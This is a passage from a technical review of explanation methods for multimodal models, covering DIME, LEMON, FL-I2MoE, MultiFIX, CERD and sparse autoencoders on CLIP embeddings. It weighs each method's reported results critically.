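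Five annotators also judged whether 52 of LXMERT's answers rested mainly on the image, the text, their interaction or a mixture. Their agreement rose from 0.18 with LIME's explanations to 0.57 with DIME's, where 1 is perfect, although nobody knew which judgments were correct. DIME's drawback is computing time, because its split requires N² runs of the model for a sample of N inputs with two modalities, and N³ with three.

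In *MultiViz*, also from 2022, Liang and colleagues used second derivatives instead of those averages to find interactions. They measured how the effect of a small change in one word's vector varies with each pixel. If a model only adds an image score to a text score, the result is zero everywhere. For the word "birds" in one caption, the method highlighted all the birds in the picture. The method is fast, but it needs access to the model's gradients, which a commercial system may not provide.

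### LEMON: one fit for both levels

*LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) aims to get modality contributions and part scores from a single calculation that treats the model as a black box. It begins like LIME. It divides each modality into parts, such as regions of similar colour in an image, words in a text and fields in a table. It then replaces random sets of parts with neutral content, in all modalities at once, and records the model's output.

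An altered input counts for less the more it differs from the original. LEMON measures that difference within each modality first, as the share of parts it has switched off. It rescales these shares and averages them, so that an image with a hundred regions doesn't drown out a ten-word question. Finally, it finds the coefficients β, one for each part, that minimise

(1/2N) Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − zᵢ·β)² + λ(1 − ρ) Σₘ τₘ‖βₘ‖₂ + λρ‖β‖₁

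N is the number of altered inputs. For the i-th one, zᵢ is a list of ones and zeros marking the parts it keeps, yᵢ is the model's output and πᵢ is the weight. The first term is the linear model's prediction error. The second penalises the Euclidean length of each modality's list of coefficients, βₘ, and can drop a whole modality by pushing its list to zero. The third penalises each coefficient separately and drops single parts from the remaining modalities. λ sets the strength of the penalties, ρ divides it between them, and τₘ corrects for differences in size and variance between modalities. Statisticians call this combination the sparse group lasso.

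Suppose the fit gives three image regions coefficients of 3, 4 and 0, and two words coefficients of 2 and 0. The two regions and one word with nonzero coefficients carried the evidence. LEMON ranks modalities by the Euclidean norm of their coefficients, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for the image and 2 for the text. Qin and colleagues report percentages by summing the absolute coefficients instead, which gives the image 7/9 of the total, or 78%.

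The linear model has no interaction term, so it can't represent how the effect of one input depends on another. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if it receives a certain patch, a certain word, or both, and 0 if it receives neither. A linear fit to the four possible masks, with equal weights and no penalties, gives the patch and the word coefficients of 0.5 each. If the model instead outputs 1 only when it receives both, the coefficients are still 0.5 each, and only the constant β₀ differs. LEMON's weights and penalties would change these numbers, but the explanation would still be a list of separate contributions.

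### How LEMON performed

Qin and colleagues compared LEMON with DIME and MM-SHAP on questions about photographs from VQA 2.0. Their main measure was a deletion test, which removes parts of the input, starting with those scored most important, and tracks how far the model's output falls. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, which gives a high deletion score. Stability is the rank correlation between scores from repeated runs.

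| Model explained | Method | Deletion score | Stability | Model runs (thousands) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DIME | 1.28 | 0.92 | 181 | 61 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.76 | 0.72 | 96 | 10 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.10 | 0.68 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 1.41 | 0.55 | 264 | 43 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.99 | 0.69 | 104 | 31 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.37 | 0.60 | 5.1 | 21 |

DIME had the best deletion score for both models, and LEMON came close with much less computation. For CLIP, the scores had a standard deviation of about 2.8 across questions, fifteen times the gap between the two methods, so their order is uncertain. The reduction in computation is also smaller than the abstract suggests. The abstract's figure of 35 to 67 times fewer model runs is for CLIP, and the range for LXMERT is 20 to 51. Its figure of 2 to 8 times less computing time is relative to DIME, while LEMON was only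 1.3 to 1.5 times faster than MM-SHAP.

Stability is the weaker point, since correlations of 0.60 to 0.68 mean that two runs on the same question can order the parts quite differently. Qin and colleagues suggest combining several runs. They also mention a benchmark on synthetic data with known answers, which would have been the most direct check, but they report no results from it.

The clinical test used CaMCheX, a model that detects abnormalities from a chest X-ray, a short clinical text and vital signs. Radiologists had drawn ellipses around the abnormal areas. Over 24 findings, LEMON assigned 68% of the weight to the image, 26% to the text and 6% to the vital signs. The eight highest-scoring image regions covered a median of 97% of the ellipse, but only about 41% of their weight fell inside it. The share inside the ellipse was 63% for fluid around the lungs and 24% for atelectasis (partial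 lung collapse), with five cases of each. Qin and colleagues kept only findings that the model scored as likely and the radiologists had marked with high certainty, so the 24 were relatively clear ones.

Overlap with a radiologist's ellipse depends on both the model and the explanation. If a model relied on a scanner's mark in the corner of the image, a perfectly accurate explanation would highlight that mark and miss the ellipse. The most informative case may be one in which the X-ray had little effect on the prediction. CaMCheX gave a 98% probability of edema, a build-up of fluid, and LEMON traced nearly all of the text evidence to the word "edema" in the clinical notes. This is a more obvious version of Agarwal's "cough" problem, because the notes had already named the condition.

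### How far to trust masking tests

A deletion test checks a method's scores by masking parts of the input. The scores themselves often come from masking, so the test and the scores can share errors. In the broadest comparison so far for documents, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 scoring methods to models that classify scanned pages, label their entries and answer questions about them. Of these models, LayoutLMv3 takes the most types of input, receiving the words, their order, their position on the page and the page image.

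Occlusion did best overall. It slides a small window over the input, replaces what is inside and records the change in output. Saifullah and colleagues used the same groups of parts and replacement values to compute and test the scores, which may favour occlusion. But two methods that work differently also ranked near the top. One uses the model's attention weights. The other, integrated gradients, adds up the output's sensitivity to each part as the input changes gradually from blank to real.

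Attention weights, occlusion and integrated gradients gave different results for which modality LayoutLMv3 was using. Saifullah and colleagues took the top-scoring 10% of parts for each scanned page and counted how many came from each modality. On one set of scanned business documents, up to 80% of the parts selected by attention weights came from the image. Occlusion also ranked the image highest but gave text and layout a moderate share, while integrated gradients ranked text highest. On shop receipts, however, occlusion and integrated gradients both indicated that the image hardly mattered. A modality-level contribution calculated by adding up part scores therefore depends partly on the method.

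Integrated gradients sometimes gave a word's text a positive score and the word's position a negative one, so the scores cancelled when added and the word seemed unimportant.

As with whole modalities, the choice of replacement for a masked part matters, and each modality needs its own replacement. Saifullah and colleagues tried combinations of replacements on random parts and kept those that hurt performance least, reasoning that extra damage probably comes from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information. For models that write text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces image regions with blurred pixels and words of the question with padding tokens. Also for these models, *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) limits the masking, reporting results for the top 10%, 20% and 30% of image regions, before large masks dominate the outcome.

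Scores for individual parts of an input can still reveal a problem that a modality's total contribution would hide. In the business documents, which came from the tobacco industry, "Tobacco" and "Cigarette" were among the highest-scoring words for several unrelated document types, so the model may have learned quirks of the collection.

### Experts for unique, redundant and synergistic evidence

DIME can show that a patch mattered in combination with the text, but not which word it combined with. *MultiSHAP* (2025) introduced an interaction score for every pair of patch and word, which works for any model that accepts masked inputs. Computing these scores takes many model runs, because 196 patches and 20 words make 3,920 pairs, and each pair needs four runs for every set of other patches and words left visible. Another approach is to build a model whose own components narrow down which pairs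 to test.

*I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) provided the basis for such a model. Its classifier contains several small networks called experts. With two modalities there are four experts, one each for information unique to the first modality, information unique to the second, redundant information and synergistic information. Each expert receives one vector for the whole image and one for the whole text, and makes its own prediction. Another network sets each expert's weight for that input, and the model outputs the weighted sum of the predictions.

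A second training loss makes the experts specialise. The model also runs with one modality's vector replaced by random numbers, and the loss compares each expert's output with its output on the original input. The image expert's output should stay nearly the same when the text is replaced and change when the image is replaced. The redundancy expert's output should stay the same in both cases, and the synergy expert's output should change in both.

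The experts' names therefore describe what the loss rewards. A network that adds an image score to a text score also changes its output when either input disappears, so it could satisfy the synergy expert's loss without any interaction between the inputs. Specialising improved accuracy on some tasks. The design raised accuracy in classifying Alzheimer's disease from 59.6% to 65.1%, and leaving out the second loss lowered it by 6.4 points. In classifying app screens, leaving out that loss lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, less than the variation between training runs.

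Each expert receives a whole image as one vector, so its weight can't show which patches mattered. Xin and colleagues left that problem to future work. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with FL-I2MoE, which gives every expert the full sequence of patch and word vectors from frozen encoders instead of pooling each input into one vector. The set of experts, the loss and the weighting stay the same.

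Attention weights and gradients inside an expert then give each patch and word a score for that expert. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with *Four Minutes*, a drama and music film about a piano teacher in a prison. For an ordinary transformer, the image scores were highest on a face and upper body in the poster. The single-modality experts in FL-I2MoE gave more weight to the piano, and the synergy and redundancy experts picked out particular pairs of words and patches.

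A "patch" here is a vector into which the image encoder has already mixed information from other patches. Kim and colleagues mask the piano by setting its vectors to zero after this mixing, so traces of the piano may remain in the surrounding vectors.

### Scoring a pair

The interaction between a patch u and a word v is the gain in f, an expert's score for the correct label, from adding both to a set S of other visible parts, minus the gains from adding each alone. InterSHAP uses the same difference for whole modalities. The exact Shapley interaction index averages this difference over every possible S. Kim and colleagues keep only the parts that matter most to the expert and average over four random sets for each pair. They set everything outside the chosen set to zero, so the expert receives only a small fraction of its usual input.

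A positive average suggests synergy. A negative one is ambiguous, since the two parts might back each other up or might conflict, so Kim and colleagues added a redundancy-gap score. Let gᵤ, gᵥ and gᵤᵥ be the gains in f from adding the patch, the word or both to S, and let g* be the larger of gᵤ and gᵥ. Then

base = max(0, min(gᵤᵥ, g*))

span = |gᵤᵥ − g*|

score = (average base) / (1 + average span)

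The score is high when one part alone gives a large gain and adding the other makes little difference. The table works through four made-up cases, each with a single set S, for the word "piano" and a patch that shows a piano.

| Case | Gain from patch | Gain from word | Gain from both | Interaction | Redundancy-gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
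| Each adds its own evidence | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Only the patch matters | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first and last cases get the same redundancy-gap score, even though the word in the last case contributes nothing and so can't back up the patch. The formula uses only the larger of the two single gains, so one strong part is enough to produce the score. The interaction separates the two cases (−2 for the first, 0 for the last), so both numbers are worth checking. A score that required the weaker part to help on its own would also separate them.

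### Testing FL-I2MoE

Kim and colleagues used three datasets. MM-IMDb pairs film posters with plot summaries, and the model predicts each film's genres. ENRICO pairs screenshots of phone apps with wireframes (simplified drawings of the same screens), and the model predicts the type of screen. MMHS150K contains tweets with images, and the model labels each tweet as hateful or not.

FL-I2MoE outperformed I2MoE on both datasets where Kim and colleagues compared them. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 60.3 to 67.9 for films, and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 51.3% for app screens. The gain can't be credited to patches and words alone, because FL-I2MoE also used CLIP's image encoder and the language model RoBERTa, which are newer than the original I2MoE's encoders, VGG for images and word2vec for text.

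The first masking test removed the highest-scoring 5% to 30% of parts. On all three datasets, this hurt performance more than removing the same number of random parts, so the scores pick out parts the model needs. The drops were also larger for FL-I2MoE than for an ordinary transformer with the same encoders. Kim and colleagues interpret this as greater faithfulness, but it might only mean that FL-I2MoE depends on fewer parts and is easier to disrupt.

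A second test grouped parts by importance and measured interactions within each group. Pairs of more important parts had stronger interactions and higher redundancy-gap scores on every dataset. This is weak support because each average covered only the top-scoring 5% to 20% of pairs. When a score is based on four samples, parts with large effects also produce large random errors, and the highest scores partly reflect those errors.

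In their most direct test of pairs, Kim and colleagues took the top 10% of parts in each modality, formed all cross-modal pairs and masked 5% of them. They compared masking the highest-scoring pairs with masking random pairs from the same pool. Lower values in the table mean that masking did more damage.

| Pairs masked | MM-IMDb (F1) | ENRICO (accuracy) | MMHS150K (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6789 | 0.5479 | 0.7004 |
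| Random, synergy expert | 0.5703 | 0.5137 | 0.6796 |
| Highest interaction | 0.5600 | 0.4795 | 0.6798 |
| Random, redundancy expert | 0.6136 | 0.5240 | 0.6839 |
| Highest redundancy-gap score | 0.5932 | 0.5171 | 0.6745 |

Kim and colleagues write that the high-scoring pairs "consistently" caused larger drops on all three datasets. The table supports this in five of six comparisons. The exception is synergy on MMHS150K, where accuracy was almost the same with the selected pairs (0.6798) as with random ones (0.6796). Some of the other gaps are also small. The ENRICO figures are consistent with a test set of 292 screens, and if so, the gap is two screens for redundancy and ten for synergy. Each dataset's numbers come from one trained model, with no estimate of how much they would vary.

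The comparison also doesn't control for how many parts are masked. With 20 patches and 20 words there are 400 pairs, and 20 random pairs would typically involve about 13 patches and 13 words. The 20 highest-scoring pairs may share a few strong parts and so involve fewer. That would put the selected pairs at a disadvantage and make the film results somewhat more impressive. But the redundancy-gap score favours pairs with one strong part, which gives them an advantage, because masking a strong part does damage whatever its partner is. A clean test would compare pairs whose members are equally important on their own. The table is modest evidence that high-scoring pairs matter, but little evidence that the scores distinguish synergy from redundancy.

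### Where the evidence was, and what it was

Suppose masking tests show that one patch of tissue determined a model's diagnosis. Masking the patch removes its texture, colour, brightness and cell shapes together, so the tests can't show which of these the model used. One model could use the texture and another the colour of the stain, and both could produce the same heatmap. Masking smaller patches doesn't solve this, because a single pixel has no texture.

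Researchers who work on heatmaps acknowledge this problem. *CE-FAM* (2025) says such maps leave "the interpretation of those pixels to the user". *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) responds to the same problem by learning directions for concepts inside an image model and mapping where each concept appears.

A debugging case in *MultiViz* shows what a heatmap can miss. Liang and colleagues examined the five neurons in LXMERT's second-to-last layer that were most active on wrong answers, and found that two of them consistently responded to questions about colour. This pointed to a weakness with colours, especially blue. LXMERT answered only 5.5% of questions correctly when either the correct answer or its own answer was "blue". The heatmaps often highlighted the right object, and the model often connected it to the right word, but still gave the wrong colour. Liang and colleagues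 then searched the code and found a bug in a widely used version of the software, which swapped the red and blue channels of each image before the model received it.

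## Can a model be built so that the features of each modality are readable?

Researchers can design a model to have only a few internal features, in a form people can read, instead of having to search its neurons as Liang and colleagues did to find LXMERT's weakness with colours. *MultiFIX* (Malafaia, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that combine an image with a table of measurements.

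### How MultiFIX works

MultiFIX starts as three neural networks. One turns the image into a few numbers at most (up to three in the later versions), and another does the same for the table. The third, the fusion network, computes the prediction from these numbers alone. The numbers are the model's features, and the small layer that holds them is called a bottleneck.

Training uses only the final labels, so nobody specifies what the features should represent. Researchers can train all three networks together, or train the image and table networks separately and then add the fusion network. They try different numbers of features for each modality and keep the version with the lowest error on held-out data.

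After training, each feature gets an explanation suited to its data type. For an image feature, Grad-CAM uses the network's gradients to draw a heatmap of the regions that contributed to it. For a table feature, genetic programming searches for a formula that gives nearly the same values as the network. The search starts with random formulas and recombines parts of the best-fitting ones over hundreds of generations. A limit on nested operations keeps the formulas short. A second search finds a formula that computes the prediction from the features. The formulas then replace the table and fusion networks, leaving only the image network.

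### A learned formula

In *Learning Multimodal Explainable AI Models from Medical Images and Tabular Data*, Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues (2025) used photographs of skin lesions along with each patient's age, sex and lesion location. They constructed a risk label from 0 to 3, which adds 2 for a melanoma and 1 for an age over 60. MultiFIX learned one image feature, I, which is high for melanomas, and one table feature, T, which is 1 if the patient is under 63. Its outputs follow the formula

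Y = 2I − T + 1

| I (melanoma) | T (under 63) | Y (risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |

(The paper's text gives the formula as 2I + T − 1, which doesn't match its own table of outputs.) The model learned the age rule backwards, as "young" instead of "old", but the formula corrects for this by subtracting T. The cut-off of 63 instead of 60 may mean that the training data had no patients between those ages. Replacing the networks with formulas lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, only from 83.8% to 83.7%. This was the best model from that training method, and the method's average was 74.6%.

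The researchers constructed the label because adding the table to the image had barely improved predictions of the real diagnosis. In the 2024 experiments on that diagnosis, the image alone gave a balanced accuracy of 80.6%, and the best combined model gave 81.2%. The reason was visible in the learned formula, which amounted to a single image feature and ignored the table. A masking test could also have shown that the table didn't matter, but here reading the formula was enough.

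### Problems with known answers

*A Step towards Interpretable Multimodal AI Models with MultiFIX* (Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 1,000 artificial samples. Each sample paired a table of ten random numbers, x₁ to x₁₀, with an image that might contain a circle, a rectangle or a triangle. The label followed one of four rules. The table below gives balanced accuracy. The last two columns are for one chosen model per rule, before and after formulas replaced its tabular and fusion networks.

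| Rule | Image only | Table only | MultiFIX, networks | MultiFIX, formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle and x₁ > x₂ | 61% | 69% | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Circle or x₁ > x₂, but not both (XOR) | 50% | 55% | 94.0% | 97.5% |
| Circle and x₁ > x₂, or no triangle and x₃ > x₄ | 66% | 67% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Four classes, one per combination of circle and x₁ > x₂ | 49% | 45% | 92.0% | 99.5% |

The formulas did better than the networks for three of the four rules, probably because the true rules were short formulas that the search could match exactly, while the networks only approximated them. The formulas may not have this advantage on real data.

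The third rule exposed a problem with the image features. The rule depends on whether the image contains a circle and whether it contains a triangle, but the model did not have a separate feature for each shape. A low value of the first feature meant a triangle without a circle, a very high value of the second meant neither shape, and a first value above the second meant a circle. The features were polysemantic even though the model had so few of them. Malafaia and colleagues could work this out by plotting the features for images whose shapes they knew, but nobody has a similar list of what to look for in a real tumour scan.

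Rules that depend entirely on the combination of inputs can also be hard to learn through a bottleneck. In the 2024 experiments, training all the networks together on an XOR rule gave 49.5%, no better than guessing. Under XOR, two samples with identical image features can have opposite labels, so the error does little to show which network to correct. Pre-training the image network and temporarily freezing it raised the result to 96.5%, but this approach failed on a three-way XOR. The 2025 version reached 89.9% on XOR without pre-training, though with a simpler rule for the table.

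### Survival after head and neck cancer

The first test on an unmodified medical task where both inputs helped came from Malafaia, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Automated and Interpretable Survival Analysis from Multimodal Data*. They predicted survival from CT scans and clinical records, with 1,653 patients for training and 670 for testing. Cox regression, a standard statistical model that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the risk of death, replaced the fusion network. The model had three image features and two clinical ones. One of the clinical features was

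C₁ = 1 / (smoking + HPV + 4.82) + (chemo + 0.202 × ECOG) / (4.76 − age)

Smoking is 1 for people who never smoked, 0 for former smokers and −1 for current smokers. HPV is 1 if the patient has the human papillomavirus, −1 if not and 0 if unknown. Chemo is 1 for patients who had chemotherapy with their radiotherapy, ECOG runs from 0 (fully active) to 3 (barely able to care for themselves), and age is normalised. A higher C₁ means a higher risk of death. The first term is 1/2.82 = 0.35 for a current smoker without HPV and 1/6.82 = 0.15 for someone with HPV who never smoked. This is consistent with medical knowledge that patients with HPV-positive tumours have a better outlook.

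A doctor can check each part of such a formula. For example, chemotherapy raises C₁, probably because doctors give it to patients with more aggressive tumours. If 0 stands for no chemotherapy, age has no effect on C₁ in a fully active patient who didn't receive it, which a doctor might question. In the other clinical feature, being older slightly lowers the predicted risk, which Malafaia and colleagues acknowledge is not what doctors would expect.

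The next table shows the share of comparable patient pairs that each model ranked in the right order. The core data had ten clinical variables and a CT scan cropped around the tumour. The extended data had sixteen variables and added a coarser scan of a wider area.

| Model | Core data | Extended data |
|---|---|---|
| Cox regression on clinical variables alone | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Neural networks throughout | 81.0% | 82.2% |
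| Network features with Cox regression | 83.7% | 82.3% |
| Simplest formulas (depth 2) | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Longer formulas (depth 3) | 82.5% | 79.3% |
| Longest formulas (depth 4) | 83.8% | 79.4% |

On the core data, the longest formulas did not reduce accuracy, but the simplest ones did slightly worse than ordinary regression that used no scan. On the extended data, no version with formulas beat that regression. Judging by the table, the formulas are the more likely cause, because Cox regression on the network's own features scored 82.3%. Malafaia and colleagues suggest that Cox regression was too simple to combine the extended features. All these figures have margins of error of around three to five points, and the researchers chose among candidate formulas by their fit on the test patients, which may inflate the results slightly.

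In the core model, the feature most strongly associated with death was an image feature, and it was one of the least readable. Its heatmaps covered the tumour and the area around it. In the extended model, the heatmaps highlighted muscle and other soft tissue, which could mean the network had detected muscle loss, a known sign of poor health. The cancer specialist on the team thought this was plausible but found the heatmaps too coarse to be sure.

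### CERD and missing data

MultiFIX needs an image and a table for every patient, but medical records are often incomplete. In ADNI, a large study of Alzheimer's disease, only about half the participants have genetic data. In *CERD*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a model that fills in missing data and tracks how much each prediction depends on the filled-in data.

CERD estimates a missing modality's internal vectors from the modalities the participant does have, and marks them as generated. An attention layer then mixes the vectors of all modalities. After that, separate classifiers called branches each make a prediction. There is one branch for all the modalities together, one for each modality and one for each pair, which makes eleven branches for four modalities. The final prediction is a weighted sum:

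p = Σ_b w_b p_b, with w_b proportional to q_b κ_b exp(β_b)

Here p_b holds the class probabilities from branch b, κ_b measures how strongly that branch favours one class, and β_b is a learned constant. The reliability q_b is 1 for a measured modality and between 0 and 1 for a generated one. For example, if a participant's brain scan is measured and their generated genetic data have a reliability of 0.25, q_b is 0.25 for the genetics branch and √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5 for the branch that combines the two. To calculate each modality's contribution, CERD divides each branch's share of the predicted class's probability equally among the modalities that branch covers.

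On ADNI, CERD classified participants as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's with 65.7% accuracy. The best of six other methods reached 64.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. CERD had a clearer advantage when Wan and colleagues removed one modality from participants with complete data, with an F1 score 5.9 points above the next best. Removing every branch except the one for all modalities lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, so the built-in explanation seems to have helped performance here.

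The contributions add up exactly to the predicted probability, but their labels may not be accurate. The attention layer mixes the modalities before the branches, so the "brain scan" branch may also use genetic information. Wan and colleagues report that a modality's contribution falls when it is generated. The contribution of genetics, for example, fell from 27.5% to 16.8%. The reliability factor makes this likely by design. They also found that two other kinds of classifier, trained separately on the same data, ranked brain scans first, as CERD did. This is evidence that the scans are informative, but it doesn't show that the scores describe CERD's calculation.

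### What each design makes readable

CERD's explanation covers only whole modalities and pairs of modalities, so it can't show which of 187 brain measurements or 387,639 genetic variants mattered. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (2026) has the same limit, because its weights are for single-modality and cross-modal "routes" through the model.

*Bridging the gap between Performance and Interpretability* (Eijpe, Lakbir and colleagues, 2026) goes further by starting from features that people can name. Its model, DIMAFx, predicts cancer survival from tissue images and gene activity. It groups genes into known biological pathways and describes each image by how much of several typical tissue patterns it contains. A pathologist still had to label these patterns, and some covered tumours of different grades. The features' contributions to the prediction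 are calculated after training with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

DIMAFx generally matched or beat other combined models on four cancers. Eijpe and colleagues interpreted the breast cancer model in detail, but there a model using only age and sex ranked patients better on a score that corrects for incomplete follow-up. The biological patterns they describe therefore come from a model whose predictions were weak by that measure.

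| Design | What people can inspect | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| CERD | Weights of modalities and pairs | Modality |
| FL-I2MoE | Scores for patches, words and their pairs | Input part |
| MultiFIX, images | Heatmap for each feature | Input part |
| MultiFIX, tables | Formula for each feature | Within-modality feature |
| DIMAFx | Labelled tissue patterns and gene pathways | Within-modality feature |

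### Should high-stakes models be readable by design?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for building readable models. An explanation produced after a black-box model is built can't match the model in every case, because a perfect match would make the original model unnecessary. If the explanation is right in 90% of cases, a judge or doctor doesn't know whether the case in front of them is in the other 10%. A readable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation that produced the prediction.

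Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. For example, American courts use a commercial system called COMPAS to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate. Rudin accepts that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, but argues that avoiding flawed decisions about people's health or freedom justifies the effort.

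MultiFIX's formulas meet this standard. They replace the networks, so they can't misdescribe them, and a poor fit lowers the model's accuracy instead of producing a wrong explanation. The image features don't meet it, because a deep network still computes them, and a heatmap may not explain what that network does. In Rudin's example, the heatmaps showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in one photograph of a dog look almost the same. MultiFIX therefore limits the problem to a smaller part of the model.

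The main objection to bottlenecks is that they limit what a model can learn. Three numbers may be enough to describe a circle and a triangle, but an abdominal scan can show hundreds of things. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to extract 343 features from a trained model's embeddings of CT scans. A larger bottleneck would allow more features, but also longer formulas and more ways for features to share meanings. With the third artificial rule, features shared meanings even though there were only two image features.

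Rudin's strongest examples use tabular data, where each column has a meaning before training starts. Pixels have no such meaning, so a readable image model needs other features that people can understand. *On Interpretability in Multimodal Biomedical Image Analysis* (2026) proposes building image models from operations that people already understand, using genetic programming to combine them. This would remove the deep network, but the model could detect only what those operations can express.

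## How are features extracted from embeddings shared by images and text?

*Glyph* avoids the limits of a small bottleneck by extracting features from a model that is already trained. CLIP and similar models suit this approach because they embed images and captions in one shared space, so a single SAE can train on both. Many features of such an SAE are readable, but most respond to only one modality. Ideally, a feature would activate for both a photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog on the sand", which would let researchers describe images in words.

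### Readable features, mostly for one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the embeddings of four models: CLIP, two similar models called SigLIP and SigLIP2, and AIMv2. The inputs came from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with captions. Common features stood for things like "red" or "two women", and rarer ones for yaks or Valentine's hearts. For each feature they computed a modality score:

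modality score = (average activation on images) / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A feature with an average activation of 0.9 on images and 0.1 on captions scores 0.9. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. When Papadimitriou and colleagues gave more weight to the features that activate most, single-modality features had nearly all of the weight.

Kaushik and colleagues call this a split dictionary. They formally define a dictionary as split if an image and a text never share an active feature, even when the text describes the image. Real dictionaries are only partly split, and the extent depends on how researchers count shared features. In one SAE that Kaushik and colleagues trained on CLIP embeddings, 5,364 of the 8,192 features were active for at least one image and at least one caption in a test set of 10,000 pairs. This count treats a feature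 as shared even if it is active for thousands of images and only one caption, although such a feature has a modality score close to 1.

A split dictionary makes features harder to name. Kaushik and colleagues trained a probe on CLIP embeddings to detect blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, then looked for the SAE directions that contributed most to the probe. They named each direction after the word or phrase with the most similar CLIP text embedding. With an ordinary SAE, the top names included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With an SAE trained to share features between modalities, they included "blond girl" and "blonde woman". These names also showed that the probe relied partly on gender.

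### Monosemanticity scores

Researchers can't inspect thousands of features by hand, so they score each feature by how similar the inputs that activate it are. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a monosemanticity score for images. A separate encoder measures the similarity of every pair of images, and the score is the average, with more weight on pairs that activate the feature strongly.

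In a made-up example, three photographs activate a feature: a dog on a beach (activation 3), a dog in snow (2) and a car (1).

| Pair | Weight (product of activations) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Beach dog and snow dog | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.9 |
| Beach dog and car | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.5 |
| Snow dog and car | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.4 |

The score is (6 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4) / 11 = 0.70. If the car activated the feature as strongly as the beach dog does, the score would fall to 0.59.

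Kaushik and colleagues extended the score to pairs of one image and one text. If the caption "a dog on the sand", also with an activation of 1, replaces the car, there are two cross-modal pairs, with weights of 3 and 2. If the caption's similarity is 0.30 to the beach dog and 0.25 to the snow dog, the score is (3 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.25) / 5 = 0.28. If the caption doesn't activate the feature, there are no such pairs and the score is 0. The cross-modal score therefore measures both whether a feature is coherent and whether images and text share it.

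CLIP-type encoders generally give lower similarities to image–text pairs than to pairs of images, so a score of 0.28 between images and text isn't necessarily worse than 0.70 between images. Kaushik and colleagues therefore compared each SAE's score with the same score for CLIP's own coordinates.

It is less clear how much SAEs improve coherence. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, measured coherence by comparing the inputs that most activate each feature with random inputs. An SAE raised CLIP's score for images only from 0.113 to 0.120 and lowered its score for text from 0.451 to 0.244. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, an anonymous paper with many of the same examples, reports that an SAE improved coherence for both images and text.

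### The modality gap

In CLIP's embedding space, photographs are closer to other photographs than to captions, and captions are closer to other captions. Weixin Liang and colleagues described this separation, known as the modality gap, in 2022. CLIP's training allows the gap because the loss only requires a photograph to be closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Researchers have also attributed the gap to mismatched training pairs and to the narrow cones that embeddings tend to occupy.

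The gap suggests that the features might split by modality simply because they encode whether the input is an image or a text. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by using each SAE direction as a classifier for modality. Many of the most active directions separated images from captions. But a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance, even though the corresponding features were active almost exclusively for one modality.

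The SAE's cutoff can explain why a feature activates for only one modality even though its direction hardly distinguishes images from text. Suppose photographs of dogs typically score 0.30 on the dog feature and captions about dogs score 0.25. If a score must be at least 0.28 to be among the K largest, only the photographs will activate the feature.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that connect the modalities. Their Bridge Score for features i and j is

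Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢ for the image × zⱼ for its caption) × (cosine similarity of directions i and j)

where z is the activation of a feature. The score is high when feature i is active for images, feature j is active for their captions, and the two directions are similar. An image feature for surfboards, for example, had high scores with a cluster of related text features. So a split dictionary still contains information about which image features and text features belong together, but a researcher has to look for it in pairs of features.

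### Is the training objective or the geometry to blame?

Kaushik and colleagues attribute the split to the training objective, which rewards only accurate reconstruction. They prove that a better-aligned dictionary exists for n image–caption pairs if each image's embedding has a similarity of more than c to its caption's, where c is above zero. If a split dictionary of p directions can reconstruct every embedding exactly, using K directions for each, then some dictionary of p + n directions can reconstruct every embedding using at most K + 1, with each image sharing at least one active feature with its caption.

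The proof constructs this dictionary one pair at a time. Because the two embeddings are similar, at least one of the image's directions, u, must point partly the same way as one of the caption's directions, v. The proof splits v into a part along u and a remainder at right angles to u, and adds the remainder to the dictionary. In the caption's embedding, u and this new direction can then replace v, so the image and caption share u.

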